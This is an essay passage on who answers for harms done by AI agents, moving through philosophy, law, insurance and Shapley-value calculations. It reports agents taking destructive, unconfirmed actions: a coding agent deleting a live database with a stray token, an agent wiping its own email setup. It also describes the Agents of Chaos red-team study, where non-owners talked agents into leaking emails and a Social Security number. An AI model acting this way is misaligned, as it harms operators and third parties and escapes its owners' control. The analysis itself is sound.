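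The deletion was plainly high-risk despite the later recovery, because when the agent sent the command, Railway's interface offered no way to undo it. Neither the agent nor Railway asked anyone to confirm the deletion. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that skipped the delay. Railway has since extended the delay to that route.

The rule therefore points to the agent's execution, and so towards Cursor or Anthropic. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of the model's own part for later. He was harder on Railway, with some justification. With a 48-hour delay, the same behaviour by the agent could have caused a morning's inconvenience instead of the loss of a database. None of Yao's four questions covers a company like Railway, which neither operated nor developed the agent.

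### How far a link can stretch

| | Davos | Maintainer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person set a goal? | Yes, a speaking slot | Yes, fixing bugs and blogging about it | Yes, a routine job on the test system |
| Does a chain link the goal to the harmful step? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the step was deleting test storage |
| Was the step within the permissions? | No, on the Times's account | Mostly | Technically yes, by agreement no |
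| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disputes all concern the link and the permissions. An operator can settle the permissions beforehand by writing them down properly, but the link will always be a matter of degree. To get Heyneman his slot, an agent could write to the organisers, offer to sponsor a session, exaggerate his achievements or threaten to embarrass somebody. Any of these might work, so each has some link to the goal. Yao's requirement of an "ordinary" connection presumably rules out the threat, but only because people do not ordinarily get speaking slots that way. The person reading the log has to judge what is ordinary, because the log cannot show it.

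An agent can also give a reason for almost any step. Yao counts declared subgoals as part of the chain, but the model itself generates the text that declares them. Suppose one agent writes "build support for the fix" before attacking a maintainer, and another makes the same attack without comment. The second appears to have drifted only because it didn't declare a link in the chain. The developer influences how much an agent writes about its plans, and benefits from a declared link because the user is completely freed of responsibility only when the goal has been substituted. Yao would hold self-serving logs against whoever designed them, which helps if a court can recognise such a log.

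It would be safer to ignore the stated reason and ask whether the step was likely to advance the goal, given what the agent could see at the time. The sponsorship clearly was. The attack was not, since insulting volunteers is a poor way to get code accepted, and deleting storage was unlikely to fix a login problem, even on a test system. But a poor method can still count as a means to the goal, and nobody can say exactly how poor it must be before it no longer does.

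Accidents raise a different problem. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Deleting notes does not help to renumber pages, so on a literal reading of the rule, no chain connects the deletion to the task and the agent must have substituted a goal. But an agent that acts by accident has no other goal. The literal reading would also free users from any share of responsibility for an accident, even if they had kept no copies, while a user whose agent overspent on purpose might still bear part of the loss. The rule would work better if it found a substituted goal only when the agent had a new aim, and treated accidents as bad execution of the original task.

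The question about high-risk boundaries avoids most of this and may be the most useful of the four. The sponsorship, the attack and the deletion all went ahead without a person's informed consent to that step, whatever the agent's reason. The question also points to a check that somebody could have built or switched on. Its weakness is that it covers too much. Every email affects a third party, so a strict reader would demand confirmation for each one. Yao asks for checks in proportion to the risk and concedes that users may get used to clicking through them.

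### Instructions from the wrong person

All three incidents began with a task from the operator. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when other people give an agent instructions. The team set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, who was its operator. Everyone else was a non-owner, who had no authority over the agent but could often talk to it.

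Natalie, a researcher, asked Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped the set-up, cutting itself off from its mail. Chris, who had to reinstall everything, wrote "You broke my toy". The email survived because the reset had not touched the copy on the mail provider's server.

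Almost nothing went wrong under a literal reading of Yao's questions. A person had set a goal, the reset was a means to it, Ash had the technical permissions, and it obtained confirmation twice. But all of this came from Natalie. When an agent talks to several people, anyone applying the rule has to ask whose goal it was pursuing and whose consent it obtained. The name on a message cannot settle this, because, as Shapira and colleagues warn, the identity someone displays does not prove their authority.

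The outsiders often needed little deceit. Two other agents, Mira and Doug, carried out most of what non-owners asked as long as it did not look harmful. Another researcher, Aditya, invented an urgent deadline and got Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused a non-owner's dangerous-sounding request for the Social Security number in an email, but granted a harmless-sounding request for the whole email, with the number included.

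Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible in such cases but say they do not have the answer. The outsider is most responsible, at least where they tricked the agent. The owners share responsibility because they gave their agents unrestricted control of a computer and no limits on the use of tools, then let strangers write to the agents. The developers share it too, because the agents did not reliably recognise when a decision belonged to their owner. It is less clear how much weight this deserves outside the laboratory, since the researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how common they were, and the agents resisted some attempts, including a request to help forge emails.

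Sometimes the outsider is another agent. Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices spread between agents, and an operator may not know that their agent has passed one on. Tracing an instruction back to a person would then require the logs of every agent it had passed through, and Yao expects this tracing to become more complicated. Agents can also accuse one another. After Ash posted about the email episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting Natalie's password "without authorization". Natalie had asked for the deletion, but nobody had asked Chris, who owned the email set-up.

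## Who answers for the system's share

Suppose everyone involved in the PocketOS deletion agreed that 60 percent of the responsibility lay with the agent's execution and 40 percent with the conditions. Crane could not collect compensation from the agent for its 60 percent. Under current law, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), AI is "mere property", with no rights, no duties and no direct liability. A share assigned to the system therefore compensates nobody unless a person, a company or a fund pays it. It also deters nobody, because the model loses nothing and the people who could improve it have less reason to do so if the blame falls on the model.

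In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) describes three kinds of gap, taken from a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles. In a *compensation gap* nobody pays for the harm, in a *culpability gap* nobody is to blame for it, and in an *accountability gap* nobody explains it in public. An insurer can close the compensation gap and leave the other two open. Philosophers have argued mostly about the culpability gap.

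### The argument for a gap

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from a condition most people accept, that someone is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator this knowledge and control by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

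A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody could have removed such errors beforehand either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Close supervision is often impossible too, because the machine works too fast or has information that its supervisor lacks. Nobody had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, so it would be unjust to blame anyone. Matthias thinks society needs these machines too much to give them up, so it has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

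The argument applies to an agent built on a language model even if the model itself stays fixed, because nobody can predict the agent's behaviour by inspecting the network. The agent's notes and instructions may also change while it works, as may have happened with MJ Rathbun's personality file.

But Matthias's argument concerns the particular error, and people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing what form it will take. Matthias partly concedes this in one footnote, which allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but in another dismisses statistical predictions because they cannot guarantee that a given lift will work. Responsibility for a risk does not require that kind of certainty. A bus company that skips brake inspections is responsible for the risk of a crash even though it cannot predict which bus will crash. Likewise,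 an operator who gives an agent permission to delete a live database is responsible for that risk without knowing when or why the agent will do it.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the argument to a future weapon that chooses its own targets. In his example, it deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and a weapon that learns will in any case make choices they did not predict. The officer who sent it did not control its choice. The machine cannot answer for the deaths either, because we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that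 armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too young to be responsible. The comparison partly works against him, because an adult does wrong by sending a child into battle, whatever the child then does. Sparrow accepts that people could hold the officer responsible, and even calls this the only possible solution, but thinks it unfair to the officer.

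His conclusion also depends on a demand specific to war. In ordinary life, people accept that some losses are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. If nobody were responsible when an agent deleted some files, that would be a reason to arrange compensation but hardly a reason to ban the agent.

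### Three ways to answer it

One reply is that the operator knowingly took the risk. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they did not know it could. Most operators of agents fall between these cases, because they know that agents sometimes destroy things but not what their own agent will do on a given run.

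Sparrow anticipated this reply. He argues that an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss, but that a weapon that really chooses its targets is different from an inaccurate one. That distinction matters only if the machine's choices are its own in a sense that takes them out of human control, and Sparrow leaves open whether any machine has reached that point. The artillery comparison seems close enough for today's agents, provided that the operator knew the risk. A shopkeeper who buys an agent because its developer promises that it always asks before paying has not accepted the risk that it will pay without asking, so the developer is responsible for that risk.

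Zoë Porter, later the lead author of the paper on the four senses of responsibility, gave a different reply in a doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021). Porter argues that losing control is part of delegating. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer makes each choice, but still answers for the result. Porter identifies three levels of *principals*, the people who delegate: the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system, and the developers who set its goals and limits. In Porter's view, the harm is as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, because they started the task, the system took their place, and they authorised it to do so. Starting something would not be enough by itself, since a person who organises a cricket match does not answer for a fielder being knocked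 out by the ball.

In Porter's view, these principals escape blame only if they were not negligent, considered whether the risk fell fairly on those exposed to it, and had a purpose good enough to justify that risk. In one of the thesis's examples, a woman takes her self-driving car to the supermarket, and it hits a child. Because shopping is a morally neutral purpose, she may be to blame even if she was not careless. Porter admits that this standard is strict. Applied consistently, it would mean that anyone who uses an agent merely for convenience is to blame for whatever harm it does to others, and few people judge ordinary driving that way.

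The account of attribution is more convincing than the test for blame. It covers even a step the operator never authorised, such as the Davos sponsorship, because the operator authorised the agent to act in their place. It also explains why someone may owe an explanation or a remedy without deserving blame. As Porter writes, "Gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility." But although the account assigns the system's share to its human principals, it does not settle how much of the harm belongs to each of them.

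Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has two patients and one ventilator. People who make such choices suffer for them, and others often blame them unfairly. A machine could choose without suffering, and Danaher thinks people should then sometimes resist the urge to find a human to blame. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that if hospital managers would have to answer for a decision they made themselves, they must also answer for it when they choose a machine to make it. Danaher replies that nobody should have to take the blame for a truly tragic choice in the first place. He limits the argument to such choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. It therefore does not excuse an operator whose agent deleted a database, since leaving the database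 alone would have wronged no one.

Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* connects some of this disagreement to a long dispute, older than AI, about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. Others would rather close the gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for the machine beforehand.

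### Blaming the nearest person, or hiding behind the machine

After a serious accident, people usually blame someone, often whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

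Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred from other instruments that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. The managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident, but they were further from the controls.

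Certification can build the same bias into a system. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. Only the pilot can officially have failed if the handover goes badly, as it did before Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Yet research on automation shows that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that normally does the work, partly because their skills and attention decline when they have little to do.

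Something similar happened after the Uber crash in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking, which might have stopped it, was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was negligent too, so a person in a crumple zone can be partly at fault, but it is unfair that they take nearly all the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

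Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer and its software instead of the technicians. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the story came out almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had done much of their work. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form in the rush after a well-publicised accident. Her cases suggest that a company should read its logs before it announces whose error caused an accident, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they do not establish how common crumple zones are.

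Medsker and Virmani (2026) say in *The accountability vacuum* that the engineer in the Kiro outage "absorbed liability" for something they had no means of interrupting. That goes too far. Amazon blamed a user without naming one, and it said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, which would have given the engineer a chance to stop it. Medsker and Virmani are more persuasive about human review in general. A company that requires someone to approve an agent's actions gains both a legal defence and a person to blame, even if the approver has no real chance to refuse.

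The opposite failure is for a company to blame the machine for its own decisions. Danaher discusses this as *agency laundering*, or obscuring one's own part in a decision by handing the decision to something else. His example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when criticized for enabling antisemitic advertising. Air Canada went further, as Medsker and Virmani recount, by arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him C$812.

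A rule against one of these failures can easily produce the other. If the nearest human is always held responsible, companies will put a badly paid reviewer next to every agent. If only those with direct control are held responsible, companies will avoid having direct control. It is fairer to ask what each party could have changed. The safety driver could have watched the road, and Uber could have left the car's automatic braking on. Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot, but Moffatt could not.

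### Companies and individuals as payers

Before anyone can pay, someone has to connect the agent to a person or company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this connection *thin identity* and illustrates how easily it could be lost. In its story, set in 2030, a user lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the plan.

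Where the connection is clear, the company that deploys an agent for its staff or customers is the easiest candidate to defend. It decided what the agent could reach, could have paid for more checks, and profits from the work. Employers already answer for their employees' misconduct on similar grounds, under a rule called *vicarious liability*. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggests this rule as a possible precedent for artificial agents. The main objection is that an employer can retrain an employee, but most companies that deploy an agent cannot repair the model. If they bear the whole execution share, the developer who could repair it has less reason to.

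The best argument for making the developer pay is that one correction by the developer can change how the agent behaves for every customer. Medsker and Virmani place developers' responsibility "closest to the harm". But a developer cannot see where a customer keeps its backups or what an access token in some forgotten file can do. If the developer paid for every deletion, customers would have less reason to look after their backups and tokens. The developer's position is also precarious because one defect could cause losses at a great many customers at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80 percent of the market for supplying models to businesses. With free software, there may be no company to claim from.

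An individual operator knows best what is on the laptop and what losing it would mean. It makes sense for private users to bear part of the loss, especially when the damage is to their own property, because otherwise they have little reason to keep copies or read warnings. It makes less sense for harm to strangers, which few individuals could afford to compensate. Liability also deters only harm that the person could have prevented. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make innumerable decisions that no human reviews, which is the purpose of delegating to them. A private user who bears the whole execution share would therefore pay for harm they often could not have prevented.

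When an AI system harms outsiders, the deploying company should usually pay first and then recover from the developer whatever part of the loss came from a defect in the model or product. The victim would have one party to claim from, and the developer would still have a reason to fix the defect. This arrangement fails when the company has no money or the loss is too large for either the company or the developer to cover.

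### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance spreads the losses an AI system causes among many payers. An operator needs it for damage to its own systems and data, and for claims by other people. An insurance pool could also compensate every victim regardless of fault. Stanford HAI suggested in 2021 that people might one day have to buy a policy before letting an artificial agent speak for them in public, as drivers in many American states must insure their cars.

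The best argument for insurance is that it can pay victims and improve the conditions an operator sets for its system. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to ask whether an agent only recommends actions or carries them out, what it can access, and who supervises it. The insurer can then charge careless operators more. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two" that an insurer might expect an agent's operators to know. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three risky abilities: handling content from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious web page and send the company's secrets to whoever wrote the page.

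Insurance also weakens the motive to take care, because the insurer bears the loss. Premiums correct this only if the insurer can estimate the risk, and the risk from AI agents is unusually hard to estimate. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so records of past losses soon describe systems that nobody uses. They recommend testing agents directly, as security firms test a company's defences. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and how much its customers stand to lose.

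The market for AI insurance is at an early stage. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that most insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning that it came from older policies whose general terms cover AI without mentioning it. An operator might therefore have cover without knowing it, or find out only by suing. Insurers are now removing that cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed clauses that have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Several large insurers filed their own, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. A few specialists sell policies written for AI, but these are expensive and often narrow. Their limits go up to $50 million, and the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

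Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the market's growth, but the report states the obstacles plainly. It forecasts cover in the billions by 2030 only if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. For catastrophes, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and government support for losses no private insurer could bear.

Even an insurance policy written for AI may not settle how responsibility is divided. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, because a single failure could leave them paying thousands of customers. Someone must then determine whether the model invented something or the operator set it up badly, and Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without proper logs. An operator who bought insurance to avoid a dispute over whether the setup or the model was at fault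 could end up having that dispute with the insurer.

### The system as a legal person

The remaining candidate is the system itself, which could answer for its share if the law let it own property. A company is not human, but it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls giving AI systems the same status possible but problematic. The European Parliament suggested "electronic persons" in 2017, and Arbel and colleagues have since developed a more detailed version of the idea.

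One proposal is the *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. A public record would list the owners. The A-corp would hold money and computing power in its own name, and victims could sue it for those assets. To sign a contract or spend money for the A-corp, an AI system would have to present a digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other systems. The owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

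The argument for this is mainly about deterrence. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to work for long periods with little supervision, so threatening their owners will often not change what the agents do. But an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If damages reduced the A-corp's assets, a capable agent would avoid causing harm in order to protect its plans. The agent need not be conscious or able to suffer for this to work, so Sparrow's objection to punishing machines does not apply.

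It does require the agent to weigh the consequences, and many of the failures described so far were not calculated. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that a deletion would affect only a test system. A fine cannot deter an agent from a mistake it does not know it is making, though the fine might encourage the A-corp's managers to check more carefully. It is also unclear how the certificate would help when an agent does damage without using it, for instance with an access token found in a stray file.

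*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that owners of ordinary companies already take excessive risks, because they can lose only what they invested, and that a new kind of legal person would give them another way to do so. The paper warns of "responsibility without retribution", in which the law has an entity to hold responsible but no person feels the consequences. An owner could put a risky agent into an A-corp with a few hundred dollars, keep the profits, and let it go bankrupt after the first serious claim. The victim could identify the owner from public ownership records, but could not collect from the owner unless the owner was also liable. A law could require every A-corp to hold enough capital or buy insurance, so that the owner or the insurer would pay. But insurers would then have to price agents' mistakes, which they already find difficult.

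## Calculating the shares

Anyone who attributes 60 percent of the PocketOS deletion to the agent needs a method for calculating that share. Computer scientists mostly measure how much each factor contributed to a particular incident. Economists look for the split that gives everyone a reason to take the precautions worth taking. The two methods can produce different shares for the same incident because one is based on cause and the other on prevention.

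### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The NESS test gives only a yes or no, so it cannot rank the over-broad role and the agent's choice as causes of the Kiro outage. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a degree of responsibility. They start with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Every vote is a cause of the victory, but each voter seems less responsible than in a 6–5 win, where any one of the six could have reversed the result.

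A factor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that factor alone to decide the outcome. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

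A party's degree of responsibility depends on the facts, including facts nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the average of the party's degrees of responsibility in all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each situation was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The man who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. Since none of them knew who had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

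The degree of blame then depends on whose beliefs go into the average. Crane did not know that the PocketOS token could delete anything, so on his actual beliefs his degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known, as with a doctor who overlooks a drug's well-documented side effects. If a careful engineer in Crane's position would have seen a 1 in 50 chance that leaving the token in a stray file would lead to such a deletion, his degree of blame by that standard is 0.02. This number is a poor basis for dividing a bill, because it is small only because the accident was unlikely and would be the same if he could have prevented the accident in ten seconds.

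The degree of blame also depends on when it is judged. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have escaped it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage is $100. The two figures are consistent, because 30 percent of such neighbours fall ill, and $100 for each who does averages $30 across all of them. But someone who hears only about the neighbours who fell ill will think the spraying more harmful than it is.

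### The Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, since the six winning voters in the 6–5 election each have a degree of 1, which makes six in total. Dividing a bill requires numbers that add up to the bill, and the usual tool is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Calculating it involves adding the factors one at a time in some order and noting how much each contributes to the result. As *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains, a factor's value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders.

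Suppose an agent deletes a database and the data are permanently lost. The operator was supposed to provide a separate backup and an approval point but provided neither, and either would have saved the data. Changing any one of the three factors, the deletion or either omission, would have prevented the loss, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. To calculate the Shapley value, we add the factors in every possible order and assign the loss to the one that completes it, which here is always the last. Each factor comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The operator's share is therefore 2/3 for the two missing safeguards, and the share for the agent's execution is 1/3.

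Now suppose that the operator left two loose permissions in place, a broad role and a stray token, and that either was enough for the agent to delete the database. The deletion again has a degree of 1. Each permission has a degree of only 1/2, because removing one changes nothing unless the other has gone as well. The Shapley value takes six orders:

| Order in which the factors arrive | Factor that completes the harm |
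|---|---|
| Deletion, role, token | Role |
| Deletion, token, role | Token |
| Role, deletion, token | Deletion |
| Role, token, deletion | Deletion |
| Token, deletion, role | Deletion |
| Token, role, deletion | Deletion |

The deletion completes the harm in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the responsibility. The role and the token get 1/6 each, so the operator's share is 1/3 in total.

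An operator who granted two loose permissions, either of which would have been enough to allow the harm, thus carries half as much responsibility as one who left out two safeguards, either of which would have stopped it. The gap widens as the numbers grow. With nine loose permissions the operator's share falls to 10 percent, and with nine missing safeguards it rises to 90 percent. The arithmetic is correct, since no single permission among nine made much difference, but an operator should not be able to reduce its share by being careless in more ways.

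The obvious fix is to count everything the operator did as one factor. Both cases then come out at half each, because the harm needed both the operator's set-up and the agent's deletion. But every other incident that needed both would also come out at half each, whether the operator left out one safeguard or nine. The agent's share also depends on how its actions are counted. The PocketOS agent searched for a token and then used it. If an agent's search and deletion count as two necessary steps, the agent's share in the case of the missing safeguards rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

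So the result depends on how someone counts the factors, which the formulas do not determine. Halpern (2014) acknowledges in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that there is no single right choice of variables, and that people who agree on the definition of a cause may still disagree about which model best describes the world. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on the choice of model, where he thinks it belongs. That is reasonable among researchers, but when money is at stake, the operator's lawyer will merge the missing safeguards into one factor and count every step the agent took, while the developer's lawyer will count every missing safeguard and merge the agent's steps.

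In the PocketOS case, the data would have survived without the deletion, without the stray token, with a delay at the hosting company, Railway, or with a recent backup stored elsewhere. If these four necessary factors count equally, each carries a quarter of the responsibility for the loss. The agent gets a quarter for the deletion, Crane a quarter for the token, and Railway a quarter for the missing delay. The last quarter depends on who is held responsible for the backups. It could go to Crane, who had no recent copy anywhere else, or to Railway, which kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

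Chockler and Halpern suggest weights for cases where some factors seem to matter more than others. If the broad role counts three times as much as the stray token, their degrees of responsibility become 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/2 each. But someone has to choose the weights, since nothing in the incident determines them.

The best defence of the Shapley value is that the alternatives are worse. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) set three requirements for dividing a group's blame. The shares must add up to the whole, swapping the parties' names must change nothing, and a party that adds more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share. An earlier theorem shows that only the Shapley value meets all three. A critic therefore has to reject one of them, and the easiest to doubt is the first, which assumes that blame can be divided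 completely. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. That may well be true of blame, but the comparison helps less with a repair bill, which somebody has to pay in full.

Friedenberg and Halpern also account for the cost of acting differently. In their example, a committee votes down a bill that everyone agrees should pass. A member has a blameworthiness of 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. This partly fixes the degree of blame, because skipping a precaution that takes ten seconds now counts against a person.

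### Applying the measures to people and AI systems

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends these measures to cases where chance plays a part. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the westbound car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the northbound car a 0.6 chance. Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Nobody could have avoided that risk, which leaves 0.88 to divide.

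The calculation starts with both cars braking and then switches them, one at a time, to what they actually did. If the westbound car switches first, the chance of a crash rises from 0.12 to 0.6. If it switches last, the chance rises from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of those increases, 0.48 and 0.80, which is 0.64. The same steps give the northbound car 0.24. The westbound car's share is larger because its braking would have reduced the chance of a crash more.

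It also seems right that, between an operator and a developer, whoever had the more effective safeguard should carry more responsibility for not using it. But Mu and Najib take each party's abilities as given. If the westbound car had tyres as bad as the northbound car's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. In the same way, an operator who never set up an approval point would appear to have had little power to intervene. The calculation has to count setting one up as something the operator could have done.

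Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares can assign a party more blame just because it contributed more to the task. This matters for delegated actions, because the agent does most of the work. They instead sort errors by whether the AI system should have asked for help. In their test, a program looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, decided the clear cases and passed doubtful ones to a "doctor", played by a stronger program. Of the 158 errors they reported, the doctor would have avoided 73, so they hold the AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking responsible for those. They do the same for another 83 that the doctor would also have got wrong, because the program never asked. They hold the doctor responsible for the other two.

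By Qi and colleagues' own account, asking would not have prevented those 83 errors. Holding the AI side responsible for them enforces a duty to ask, which may be a good duty, but the AI side's share then no longer measures what it caused. Qi and colleagues also don't divide that share between the AI system and its designers. Since the system cannot pay, the designers would presumably bear all of it.

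*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious scheme, which would give a share to every party behind an agent, including the makers of its add-on tools. A party's share is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, but is zero if a reasonably informed party in its position could not have foreseen that harm. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but failed to, though the formula does not set the remainder's size. The parties would write down before deployment how much weight each kind of obligation carries.

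To know how much a party raised the probability of harm, we have to compare the actual run with one in which that party decided differently, and nobody observes the second run. Hu and colleagues admit that their measure is a theoretical anchor. Their experiments show that a monitor can often tell from the early part of an agent's log that the run is likely to fail. For instance, when a web agent left its assigned site for an outside search engine, the estimated risk of failure was 0.434. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the platform operator, for not enforcing limits on navigation. That may be fair, but it is their judgment about who should have set the limit, and the 0.434 does not measure the platform's contribution. As *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues, a record of who influenced what cannot by itself determine who is responsible. This matters less to engineers,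 who can use Shapley values to find the faulty step in a system of several agents, as *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does, without deciding who is responsible for it.

People also divide blame differently from the formulas. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a study in which one party asked for money and the other decided to get it by hacking banks. Participants saw the hacker as more of a cause and more to blame, whether the hacker was the human or the AI system. A Shapley calculation that treats the request and the hacking as two necessary factors would assign half to each. Mock jurors also readily give percentages when asked, although about a third of those in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assigned part of the fault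 to the AI system itself.

### Shares by prevention

Economists care more about preventing future accidents at a reasonable cost than about who caused past ones. According to a reference entry on FindLaw, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that accident law, as well as doing justice, should minimize the total cost of accidents, preventing them, insuring against them and administering the rules. Steven Shavell later compared legal rules by the incentives they create, notably in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

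In an invented example, a company operates a coding agent on live data. If nobody takes precautions, the expected loss (the average over many years) is 1,000 a year. The operator can spend 100 on tested backups and on reviewing destructive commands. The developer can add a confirmation step before irreversible deletions, at a cost of 20 per operator.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
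|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Operator only | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Developer only | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Both | 120 | 80 | 200 |

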